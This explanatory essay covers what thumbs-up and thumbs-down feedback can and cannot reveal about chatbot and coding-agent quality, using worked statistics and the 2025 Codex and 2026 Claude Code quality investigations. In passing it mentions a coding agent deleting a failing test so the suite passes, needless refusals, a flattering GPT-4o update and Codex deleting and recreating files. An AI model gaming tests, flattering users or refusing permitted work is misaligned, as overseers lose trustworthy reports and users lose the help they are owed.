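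Users' beliefs about the consequences of flagging can also change what a flag means. Someone who thinks a thumbs-down will personalise future answers may use it for matters of taste. Frik and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who fears a report will bring in the police may not make one. Telling users that the company will receive the whole conversation could discourage flags on private subjects. Reading a privacy notice did not change most participants' feelings about giving feedback, but they were imagining problems with online shopping. People discussing an illness or a divorce might react differently.

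### When a redesign breaks the record

Flags from before and after a redesign are hard to compare. In the earlier chatbot example, the company receives 700 flags a week, and that number would double if it made the button easy to find by moving the thumbs out of a menu.

If the company releases a new model on the same day it moves the thumb buttons, it can't tell how much of any increase in flags comes from the model. A staggered rollout separates the two effects. The company randomly divides its users into two equal groups and moves the buttons for group A first. Suppose it then releases a model that produces 20% more faults of every kind.

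| Week | Change | Flags, group A | Flags, group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; thumbs in a menu | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| 2 | Visible thumbs for group A | 700 | 350 | 1,050 |
| 3 | New model for everyone | 840 | 420 | 1,260 |
| 4 | Visible thumbs for group B | 840 | 840 | 1,680 |

In week 2 both groups use the same model, but group A sends twice as many flags, so the new position multiplies flags by 2. Group B keeps the old button until week 4, and its flags rise from 350 to 420 when the new model arrives, a factor of 1.2. Together the factors account for the whole increase:

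700 × 2 × 1.2 = 1,680

The week 2 comparison is more reliable because the company assigned the new button at random. The factor of 1.2 comes from comparing different weeks, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed for everyone in week 3, such as an influx of new users. To isolate the model's effect, the company would have to release the model to a random group first, as it did with the button.

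If a new design doubles the number of flags, the company cannot continue the old series by halving the new counts, because the increase may be uneven. Complaints about slow replies might triple while complaints about dangerous advice hardly rise. Some of the extra clicks may also come from curiosity and fade after a few weeks. Keeping a small group of users on the old design for several months would show whether the extra clicks fade.

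Feedback controls in deployed products change often enough to affect comparisons over time. In May 2023, a thumbs-down in ChatGPT opened a box for written comments. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that by May 2024 users saw a list of categories instead. The numbers of explained reports from the start and end of that year are therefore not directly comparable, because they came from different forms.

Outsiders face a harder task because they seldom know when a company has changed its feedback buttons. In the Claude ratings that Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied, the approval rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 77.1% a month later. A new layout, a better model or a different mix of users could cause such a rise.

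Companies can also redesign a reporting system to reduce complaints. ProPakistani, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Facebook cut human review of hate-speech complaints and made other changes to lower their number. This helped make its automated enforcement look better than it was. These complaints were about a named category of content, so a count of explained reports is no safer from this problem than a count of unexplained flags.

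### Phones, command lines and unattended agents

The same model often reaches people through several products with different feedback controls. Frik and colleagues found services that asked for praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on the phone, and others whose phone version had no feedback control. Suppose web users leave 800 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 80%. Adding 200 complaints from a phone app that can't collect praise lowers the combined rate to 67%. The combined rate would keep falling as more people switched to their phones, so the company should calculate the rate separately for each product.

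People using voice have even less opportunity to flag. Someone who talks to a chatbot while driving can't safely press an icon. They can object aloud, which counts as implicit feedback, or look for a transcript later if the product keeps one. Frik and colleagues suggest letting people give feedback by voice, partly to include users with low vision or lower literacy.

On a command line, users type instructions instead of clicking, so they have to know that a feedback command exists. A company can increase the number of reports by advertising the command, as OpenAI has done. Default settings also affect reporting. Anthropic turns off Claude Code's `/feedback` command by default for customers who reach Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but leaves the session survey on. If a fault arose on only one of those services, Anthropic might have to rely on users who agreed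 to upload a transcript after the survey.

Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to it directly. The answers go back to that software, so the model's provider can't add a flag button. A developer can add one, as Kilo does, but the ratings go to the developer, who may never pass them on. Counting these API answers in the flag rate makes it misleading. If 10 million chatbot answers draw 10,000 flags, the rate is 0.1%. Adding 10 million API answers that nobody could flag lowers it to 0.05%, even though users are no more satisfied. The provider should leave such answers out of the rate.

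Flags reveal less about agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, even when users have a feedback button. A coding agent may work for hours while the programmer is away, so the programmer sees only the finished result. If the agent deleted a failing test to make the test suite pass, the programmer may still give the session a good rating. A bad rating is hard to trace because it could refer to any of several hundred steps. If the user uploads the transcript, as Claude Code allows, a reviewer can search it for the step that went wrong. But an agent that updates a database every night will get no flags if nobody reads the results, however badly it performs.

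## What a flag rate can measure

A provider can't work out from thumbs ratings alone what share of its chatbot's answers are bad, even if its group of users is stable and its feedback button never changes.

### Two counts and three unknowns

Call the total number of answers N and the share that are good q. Let a be the response rate for good answers and b the response rate for bad ones. To give the thumbs their best chance, suppose that people press thumbs-up only on good answers and thumbs-down only on bad ones. The expected counts are then

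thumbs-up = N × q × a

thumbs-down = N × (1 − q) × b

The provider knows N and both counts but not q, a or b, and two equations can't fix three unknowns.

Suppose that, of 100,000 answers, 450 get a thumbs-up and 300 a thumbs-down. Every row of this table produces exactly those counts.

| Good answers (q) | Response rate, good (a) | Response rate, bad (b) | b ÷ a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 3% | 6 |
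| 75% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2 |
| 60% | 0.75% | 0.75% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.67 |

The top row describes a good chatbot whose users are six times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. In the bottom row half the answers are bad, but users are somewhat keener to praise than to complain. Dividing one equation by the other shows what separates the rows:

q ÷ (1 − q) = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × (b ÷ a)

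The thumbs supply the first factor on the right, which is 1.5 here, but the provider has to get b ÷ a from somewhere else. The approval rate, 60% here, equals the share of good answers only if people rate good and bad answers equally often.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the full range of q consistent with such counts. The lower limit treats every unrated answer as bad, and the upper limit treats every one as good. In the example, q could be anywhere from 0.45% to 99.7%. Ten times as much traffic with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates would not narrow this range.

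A large number of ratings can even make matters worse by making a wrong figure look precise. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of addresses, was off by about four points.

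They use a formula that splits the error of a survey average into three parts:

error = correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × standard deviation

Here n is the number of responses, and the correlation is between responding and having the thing measured. With 750 thumbs on 100,000 answers, the square root is about 11.5. If 90% of answers are good, the standard deviation is 0.3, and a correlation of only −0.087 between being good and getting a rating lowers the approval rate to 60%. The 750 thumbs then estimate the share of good answers about as accurately as one answer picked at random would. If 75% of answers are good and the approval rate is still 60%, they are about as accurate as eight random answers.

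### Reweighting the thumbs

A provider can correct for the part of the bias that comes from differences between topics. Suppose the 100,000 answers, 90% of which are good, divide as follows.

| | Coding | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Good answers (unknown to the provider) | 15,000 | 75,000 |
| Response rate, good (unknown) | 1% | 0.4% |
| Response rate, bad (unknown) | 4% | 2% |
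| Thumbs-up | 150 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 43% | 75% |

Coding makes up a fifth of the answers but nearly half of the thumbs, so it drags down the overall approval rate. Reweighting by topic, which statisticians call post-stratification, gives each topic its share of all answers instead:

0.20 × 43% + 0.80 × 75% = 69%

That is closer to the truth than 60% but still 21 points too low.

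Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure. It treats each rated answer as representing several unrated ones, and gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be rated. In coding, 350 of 20,000 answers have a rating, or 1.75%, so each rating represents about 57 answers. Outside coding, the chance of a rating is 0.5%, so each represents 200. With these weights, the 450 thumbs-up represent about 69,000 good answers.

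Both methods fail here because unhappy users respond more often than happy ones within each topic, four times as often in coding and five times as often elsewhere. A thumbs-up on a coding answer should stand for 100 answers, since only 1% of good coding answers get one, and a thumbs-up elsewhere should stand for 250. With those weights, the estimate is exactly 90%. But the provider would have to know the response rate for good answers in each topic, which is one of the unknowns.

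In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed how well weighting works when the probabilities are right. They took film ratings, filled in the missing ones by computer, and then hid most of them using probabilities they had chosen. For one set of predicted ratings, the true average error was 0.102. The weighted estimate was also 0.102, while the unweighted estimate was 0.011. They also note that when the chance of rating a film depends on the rating itself, estimating that chance by counting requires a small random sample.

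Weighting by user demographics has the same weakness. The US Census Bureau's vaccination survey, another of the three Bradley and colleagues examined, adjusted for age, sex, education and race but still overstated uptake by 14 percentage points. Within each of those groups, vaccinated people may have been more willing to answer.

### Assuming the response rates

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco try to estimate the quality of a chatbot's answers from user feedback and rough assumptions about how often users respond, without checking any of the answers. To test this on answers whose quality was already recorded, they used 5,000 prompts, with four answers each, from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from 1 to 10. They counted an answer as good if it scored 7 or more, and 62.5% did.

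To sort the prompts into topics, the researchers used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists. They shortened the lists with a program called UMAP and used another, HDBSCAN, to find 18 dense groups. They dropped the prompts that did not fit a group, which accounted for 9,768 of the 20,000 answers.

They then simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each topic, they set the response rate for good answers at random between 2% and 12%. For bad answers, they multiplied that rate by a random factor between 1 and 10. Every simulated user who responded gave a rating that matched GPT-4's verdict.

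Their main model is *hierarchical*: each topic has its own quality and response rates, but topics are treated as similar to one another. If a topic has few ratings, the model pulls its estimate towards the average of the others. This reduces noise but doesn't show whether silent users were happy. So the most successful version also includes *priors*, which are assumptions about likely values that the model combines with the data. The priors put the response rate for good answers at around 7% and the rate for bad answers at around 2.5 times that, with a fair amount of leeway on both. They constrain quality itself very little.

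| Method | What it assumes about response rates | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The same for all answers | 26.2% | none |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Differ only by topic | 37.9% | none |
| Basic hierarchical model | Differ only by topic | 36.4% | 33.1 to 39.5% |
| Model without topics | One rate for good, one for bad | 37.1% | 18.7 to 58.6% |
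| Shared-rates model | One rate for good, one for bad, in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2 to 86.0% |
| Hierarchical model, weak priors | Differ by topic and quality | 30.0% | 14.0 to 52.7% |
| Hierarchical model, informative priors | As above, with typical values assumed | 54.8% | 37.6 to 72.0% |

Only the last model's interval includes the true figure of 62.5%. Across 50 newly generated sets of response rates and thumbs, its interval always included the true figure, and the basic model's never did. The successful intervals were typically about 40 points wide, however, and a company with an interval of 38% to 72% can't tell whether most of its chatbot's answers are good.

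The result also depends heavily on how close the assumed response rates were to the simulated ones. The average of 2% and 12% is 7%, exactly the typical rate in the prior. In the main simulation, about 4.4% of all answers got a thumbs-up, and simply dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 62%, which is almost the right answer. An assumed rate of 5% would have given 87%, and 10% would have given 44%. The full model's estimate would not change quite as much, because the model also uses the thumbs-down and treats 7% as a rough guide.

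Operators don't know the right rate, so Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from a dashboard. The operator pretends that half the answers are good. The typical response rate for good answers is then twice the share of answers with a thumbs-up, and b ÷ a is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. For the 450 and 300 thumbs in the earlier example, this gives a rate of 0.9% and a ratio of 0.67, the values in the bottom row of the first table. Values set this way fit any product's counts perfectly when q is 50%, because the method assumes 50% from the start.

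They deny that this is circular, arguing that the priors allow for any quality between 30% and 70%, a range they call "wider than is reasonable for any commercial LLM product." But if the chatbot in the example were 90% good, the true b ÷ a would be nine times the assumed value, which is very unlikely under the priors. The test did not expose this problem because the true quality was 62.5%, within that range.

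The priors can also make the estimate worse. When the researchers simulated users who rated good and bad answers equally often within each topic, the approval rate was off by 2.5 points and the best model by 12.5, because the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there. At the largest bias they tried, with bad answers up to 30 times as likely to get a rating, the model was off by 13 points and the approval rate by 43. The method would therefore help an operator who is sure that unhappy users respond much more often, but the operator would need some evidence for that belief.

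Other features of the test make it easier than real use. About 17% of the simulated answers received a thumb, but Morandi and Viswanathan estimate 0.5% to 5% for deployed products. Fewer thumbs should make the intervals even wider. Dropping 49% of the answers would be awkward in practice, because unusual requests may be the ones a chatbot handles worst. The test also used GPT-4's score in place of a human opinion, and no simulated user marked down a correct answer for being unwelcome.

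Their best-known figure comes from outside the experiment. They write that a deployed product had an approval rate of 34% when its true quality was 83%. Their source is Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi is an author of both works. In the 2026 paper, they call the 83% "recovered", which suggests that a correction method produced it, and acknowledge that the earlier document had no public, reproducible experiment. They don't explain how anyone checked the 83%, which also lies outside the 30% to 70% range that they consider more than wide enough. For both percentages to be right, users would have to rate bad answers more than nine times as often as good ones overall, which is only one of many possible ratios.

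### Measuring the unrated answers with another model

A provider that keeps transcripts also has information about users who give no feedback. Chen and colleagues propose having a language model read every conversation and record something related to quality, such as whether the assistant solved the problem. The method can work even if these labels are quite inaccurate, as long as the errors follow the same pattern in rated and unrated conversations of the same true quality.

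Suppose a model acting as a grader passes 90% of the answers with a thumbs-up and 30% of those with a thumbs-down. If it passes 84% of the unrated answers, the share x of those that are good must satisfy

0.90 × x + 0.30 × (1 − x) = 0.84

so x is 90%. Had the grader passed 75% of them, x would be 75%. The provider can now tell the top two rows of the first table apart, although the grader is often wrong about individual answers. With more rating levels, such as five stars, a simple pass or fail usually narrows the range without settling on one figure.

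In partly simulated experiments on real customer-service conversations, this method produced ranges about 89% narrower than those from the counts alone. Given the customer's rating, the grader's verdicts added little or nothing to predictions of who would respond, as the method requires.

Chatbots may violate the requirement more often. Users flag the faults they notice, so a flagged answer is likely to be more obviously bad than an unflagged bad answer, which a grader may also find harder to spot. Suppose the true quality is 75%, and the grader passes 30% of flagged bad answers but 60% of unflagged ones. It would pass about 82.5% of the unrated answers, and the equation would estimate their quality at 87.5%. Chen and colleagues offer a way to widen the range to account for such violations, but the analyst has to decide how large a violation to allow.

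### What 400 audited answers add

The direct remedy is a random audit. The provider draws answers at random, whether or not anyone rated them, and asks qualified reviewers to judge each one. Users no longer determine which answers are reviewed, so their response rates don't affect the result.

Suppose reviewers examine 400 of the 100,000 answers and judge 40 to be bad. Only about three of the 400 will have a thumb, so nearly all of the reviewers' judgments add new information. The estimate is that 10% of the answers are bad, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 13%. If only 75% of the chatbot's answers were good, the reviewers should have found about 100 bad ones, so the audit rules out that possibility and both of the lower rows in the table.

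The audit also reveals the response rates. If between 7,000 and 13,000 answers were bad and 300 drew a thumbs-down, users flagged between 2.3% and 4.3% of the bad answers. They gave a thumbs-up to about 0.5% of the good ones. Until the product or its users change much, the provider can use these rates to interpret later thumbs. If the next 100,000 answers draw 435 thumbs-up and 390 thumbs-down, then

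435 ÷ 0.5% = 87,000 good answers

390 ÷ 3% = 13,000 bad answers

The two figures add up to 100,000, as they should. If a redesigned button had doubled both response rates, the figures would add up to about 200,000, and the provider would know that it needed a new audit. Some changes would not show up in the total, such as a rise in one response rate that offset a fall in the other.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared the ratings that users of Yahoo's internet radio had volunteered with the ratings the same people gave to ten randomly chosen songs in 2006. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. This was partly because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, but about 65% also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

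A small random sample can make a large biased one much more useful. Schnabel and colleagues later used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how likely people were to volunteer each number of stars. They used these estimates to weight more than 300,000 volunteered ratings, from which they predicted what people would think of other songs. The average squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99. Later recommendation research, such as *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023), has developed the idea.

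Reviewers' mistakes distort an audit's results. If reviewers catch 80% of bad answers and mark 5% of good ones as bad, a chatbot with 10% bad answers will appear to have 12.5%. Privacy rules can also leave some users out of the sample. A sample of 400 answers spread over ten languages is too small to give a precise rate for each. If four of the 40 answers in one language are bad, the true rate in that language could be anywhere from about 3% to 23%.

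OpenAI has measured answers directly on a larger scale, and published a chart of factual errors in ChatGPT production traffic when it launched GPT-5. At least one major incorrect claim appeared in 4.8% of answers from the GPT-5 version that reasons before replying, and in 22.0% of answers from an older model, o3. Most flag rates reported for other products are around 1% or lower, so these errors could easily outnumber flags for all faults combined.

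### Harms too rare for a small audit

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice. An audit of 400 random conversations has a 96% chance of finding none. The provider would have to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 400 is not very reassuring, because that result is consistent with a rate as high as 75 in 10,000.

Reading flagged conversations can be a better way to find such cases. There would be ten in 100,000 conversations. If users flagged two of the ten, staff who read all 300 flagged conversations would find both. Reading 400 random conversations would find 0.04 on average. But staff can infer little from the two flagged cases about how many others there are, and if users don't recognise the advice as dangerous, they may not flag any of these cases.

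Measuring rare harms usually requires automated graders. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used them on their 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for distorting a user's grasp of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. Even at a tenth of that rate, a sample that large would contain about 150 cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar exercise before the model's release. OpenAI randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data for improving models, replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy, but cautions that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If the system wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as a violation, it would add about ten false cases per 100,000, more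 than the 8.6 reported. Human reviewers could check the answers labelled as violations, but they would not see harmful ones that the system had passed.

### Comparisons that don't require q

To compare GPT-5.6 with its predecessor, OpenAI ran both through the same simulation, so that flaws in the procedure would affect both figures. Flags allow a similar comparison in an A/B test. If users of versions A and B are equally likely to flag a bad answer, the unknown response rate b cancels:

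flag rate of B ÷ flag rate of A = share of bad answers in B ÷ share of bad answers in A

Suppose each version gives 100,000 answers, and users flag 300 of A's and 360 of B's. The best estimate is that B gives 20% more bad answers. The share of bad answers could have risen from 10% to 12% or from 25% to 30%, and the flags can't be used to tell which. Allowing for chance, the increase could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%. The uncertainty is greater if a few people sent many of the flags, because flags from the same person aren't independent opinions.

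Detecting the same difference with an audit would take far more work. Reviewers would have to examine nearly 4,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate of bad answers from a 12% rate. Flags take almost no work to collect, and a product with enough traffic will have thousands of them.

The comparison assumes that users are as likely to flag a bad answer from B as one from A. This may not hold even when users are randomly assigned, because the two versions can have different kinds of faults. Suppose version A is the chatbot from the earlier example, which drew 700 flags because users flagged 10% of its 5,000 needless refusals and 1% of its 20,000 invented citations. Over the same number of answers, version B makes 2,000 needless refusals and 40,000 invented citations. If users flag each kind of fault at the same rate as before, B draws 200 + 400 = 600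 flags, about 14% fewer than A, although it gives 42,000 faulty answers instead of 25,000. A change in tone can have a similar effect, as when OpenAI's A/B tests favoured an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Comparing approval rates relies on the slightly different assumption that the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users stay in the same proportion. A change that multiplies both rates equally doesn't affect the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. If version B's layout made people twice as likely to rate any answer, its flag rate would double but its approval rate would stay the same. A provider that tracks both is therefore less likely to mistake the effect of a more visible button for a worse model.

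Users are not randomly assigned to languages, countries or months, so the groups being compared may differ in how readily they flag. A flag rate twice as high in French as in German could mean that the French answers are worse, or that French speakers complain more. The vaccination surveys show that such comparisons can be badly wrong. In March 2021 the Facebook survey's ranking of US states by vaccine uptake agreed only weakly with the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement). The survey also overestimated uptake by a few percentage points in January and by 17 in May, so it exaggerated the increase over those months. To check whether the French answers are worse, a provider can audit a random sample of answers in each language, using reviewers who apply the same standard to both.

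## Noticing that something has changed

The number of flags varies from day to day even when the model, its users and the feedback button stay the same, so the provider first has to decide whether a rise is large enough to investigate.

### How much the count varies by chance

Take a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, of which users normally flag 0.5%. Its *baseline*, the count to expect when nothing is wrong, is 5,000 flags a day. If every answer had the same small chance of drawing a flag, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the daily count would be

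√(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 71

On about two days in three, the count would then fall within 71 of the baseline.

An alarm threshold is the count at which somebody starts investigating. If the company sets it two standard deviations above the baseline, at 5,141 flags, chance alone will trigger it about eight times a year. Raising it to three standard deviations, or 5,212 flags, reduces false alarms to about one every two years, but the company will miss more real faults.

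Now suppose a bug affects 0.25% of answers and raises their flag rate from 0.5% to 5%. Those 2,500 answers draw 125 flags a day instead of about 12, so the total rises by about 112, or only 1.6 standard deviations. On any given day, the lower threshold has about a one in three chance of catching the bug, and the higher one about one in twelve.

Waiting makes the bug easier to detect. Over a week it adds nearly 800 flags to a baseline of 35,000, which is 4.2 standard deviations if counts vary only by chance. But real counts vary for many other reasons, including weekends, changes in who uses the product, redesigned controls, and the occasional angry user who flags forty answers in a row. If such things typically move the daily count by another 3%, the daily standard deviation grows from 71 to about 166. The bug then amounts to 0.7 standard deviations in a day and 1.8 in a week. A company should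 therefore estimate the scatter from its own past counts, comparing Mondays with Mondays, instead of trusting the formula.

The choice of baseline matters too. If a fault spreads slowly and raises the daily number of flags by ten each day, that number will be 600 above normal after two months. A company that compares each day with the average of the previous seven will never see a gap of more than about 40, because the baseline rises too. A fixed baseline from two months ago would reveal the rise, but the comparison would also reflect everything else that had changed since then.

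### The same fault in a slice

Suppose all 2,500 affected answers come from one group of servers that handles 1% of the traffic. That 1% is a *slice*, a part of the traffic defined by a recorded property, in this case which servers produced the answer.

| | All traffic | Affected servers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual flags | 5,000 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 71 | 7 |
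| Flags with the fault | 5,112 | 162 |
| Size of the rise | 1.6 standard deviations | 16 standard deviations |

The fault produces the same 112 extra flags in both columns, but in the slice they triple the count. The extra 3% of daily variation amounts to only one or two flags there. The company can also compare these servers with all the others on the same day, which removes the effect of anything that changed flagging everywhere, such as a holiday or a new button.

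This works only if the company has recorded the right property. If it sorted the same flags by language, with 100 equally common languages and the faulty servers handling all of them, each language would go from about 50 flags to 51. The coding assistant Kilo's ratings include little beyond the provider and the model, so it could look for a hardware fault this way only if it could match the ratings to server logs.

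### Searching a thousand slices

A company doesn't know in advance which slice contains the fault, so it will want to check them all. If it records ten properties of each answer, such as language, topic and server group, and each property has 100 equally common values, it has 1,000 slices with about 50 flags each. Some will look alarming every day by chance. The last column below shows how often each threshold would catch a moderate fault that raised a slice's expected count from 50 to 75.

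| Alarm threshold for each slice | False alarms among 1,000 slices | Chance of catching the moderate fault on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 65 flags | 24 a day | 89% |
| 72 flags | 2 a day | 65% |
| 81 flags | 1 a month | 26% |

The slice with 162 flags would stand out at any of these thresholds, but the moderate fault gets harder to find as the company searches more widely. As a compromise, the company could investigate only if the same slice reaches 72 flags on two consecutive days. If daily counts are independent, false alarms fall to about one every eight months, and the moderate fault has a 42% chance of triggering an alarm by the end of its second day.

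A provider can reasonably accept many false alarms if each one takes little work to check. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared its simulated answers with those of GPT-5.5, and it published the threshold it used. It applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI treated a probability below 10% as a sign of real change and did not correct for the number of categories it tested. It found two changes in disallowed content: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. With a 10% threshold, a comparison of ten categories could produce one such finding by chance, so each finding is more a reason to look again than evidence that the model has changed. These figures came from automated labels, but the same arithmetic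 applies to user flags.

### Codex in October 2025

On 15 September 2025 OpenAI launched gpt-5-codex, a new model for its coding agent, Codex. Over the following weeks, more and more users complained publicly that Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team investigated even though neither its own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed an obvious decline.

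OpenAI began by collecting better reports. A new version of the `/feedback` command let users choose "bug", "good result", "bad result" or "other" and add an explanation. Engineers could trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. A "bad result" with no explanation gave them little more information from the user than a thumbs-down, but the technical record made even that report useful. All OpenAI employees also switched to the same setup as outside customers, so that they would encounter the same faults.

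OpenAI advertised the command to get enough reports to spot anomalies in any server cluster or type of hardware. That takes a lot of reports. The team was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day, but a cluster that handled 1% of the traffic would account for only about one in every 100. At 100 issues a day, chance alone would give that cluster four or more on about one day in 50. If the team treated four as an alarm, it could expect about two false alarms a day across 100 such clusters.

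Implicit feedback offers far more data, since every user either keeps using the product or stops. The team trained models to predict hourly user retention from properties of the requests, including the hardware, server cluster, software version, operating system, time of day and subscription plan. It also tested Codex directly on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse in the tests, and the retention analysis partly supported this, so OpenAI removed them. The direct tests are the stronger evidence, because searching that many properties can turn up patterns by chance, and people may stop using Codex for reasons unrelated to its quality.

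The other findings owed more to what users had written.

| Complaint or suspicion | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Poor work in long sessions | Accuracy fell as Codex repeatedly summarised a conversation to free up space, and a growing share of sessions used this feature |
| Tasks taking much longer | No general slowdown, but in a few sessions the model kept retrying with longer time limits |
| Answers switching language mid-sentence | A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of words, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions |
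| Files deleted and created again | The model sometimes resorted to this when an edit failed, which was risky if something interrupted it |

The language bug affected about as small a share of traffic as the fault in the worked example, which barely changed the total number of flags. But the bug is unmistakable when users describe it. One of the answers in Tibo's account explains some code in English and then finishes in Korean. A handful of users describing such answers would give engineers something definite to look for, while thumbs-down flags from the same users would be indistinguishable from the other flags that day. In this case, the team found the bug in the code first and then matched it to the reports.

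The team found no evidence for many of the suspected problems. It reviewed more than 100 past changes to the software that passes requests to the model and found two stray newline characters, which had no effect on performance. Tests of successive Codex versions, web search and recent changes to the model's instructions showed no drop in quality.

OpenAI attributed the complaints to several small faults and to changes in how people used Codex, such as heavier use of the summarising feature and more complicated setups. It found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The volume of complaints had justified an investigation when the overall metrics did not, but it had also suggested a general decline that the team didn't find. OpenAI didn't publish the number of complaints over time or an estimate of how many each fault could explain. Codex was also gaining users, so complaints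 would have increased somewhat even if quality had stayed the same.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that its coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither the staff's own use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the faults. Anthropic eventually traced the reports to three changes in the software around the model that were large enough to matter.

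| Active in 2026 | Change | Who met the problem | What happened in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default "effort", which governs how long the model reasons, went from high to medium | Users who kept the default | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour | The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
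| 16 to 20 April | New instructions limited the length of replies | Users of three models, including the new Claude Opus 4.7 | Weeks of tests found nothing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days. The third began six days after Anthropic fixed the second. Because each affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The deletion bug, for example, could have affected someone every day if they returned to the same session after lunch, but might never have affected someone who opened a new session for every task.

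Slicing would have worked well for the deletion bug, but only if somebody had thought to compare sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that had not. An ordinary test is unlikely to include an hour's break. The change in effort would have been harder to find this way, because it affected most users and hurt each of them less. The company could have seen it by comparing people on high and medium effort, but people who change a default setting probably do harder work and expect more than those who leave it alone.

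The high volume of complaints reflected real problems, as Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, but it was consistent with several causes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic executives at first pointed to changes the company had made deliberately to reduce waiting and token use. The effort setting was such a change, but the deletion bug was not, and a count of thumbs-down would not have separated complaints about the two.

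The complaints could be told apart by their content. Some users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, as one would expect from a model that has lost its reasoning from earlier steps. Others wrote that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because each time the bug deleted reasoning, it also prevented the system from reusing work it had already stored. Even so, the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It says that people who used the `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to identify and fix the problems. It does not mention any help from the ratings in its session survey, which come without an explanation.

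One exchange shows how an explained report can rule out a suspected cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, read five transcripts that a user had submitted. Every request had used high effort, so the new default could not have been the cause. In the turns where Claude had invented details, such as a version number for the payment service Stripe, it had done no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn, and suggested switching it off. The user soon replied that the results were still poor, and adaptive thinking is not among the three causes that Anthropic later published. The five transcripts ruled out one explanation for those sessions, but they could not show how common the problem was or confirm that adaptive thinking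 was responsible.

### A user's session logs

Claude Code stores logs on the user's computer, so heavy users can look for changes themselves. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a widely read complaint on the software site GitHub in early April 2026, with data analysis by Ben Vanik. Vanik, posting as benvanik (2026), says in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude wrote the text from his own data. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

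| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The interruptions are implicit feedback, since users usually stop an agent when they see it going wrong. They rose again to 11.4 per 1,000 between 24 March and 1 April, when the deletion bug was active most of the time. The other two rows describe what the model did, which makes them more specific than any rating. An engineer who learns that Claude now edits files without reading them can test for that behaviour.

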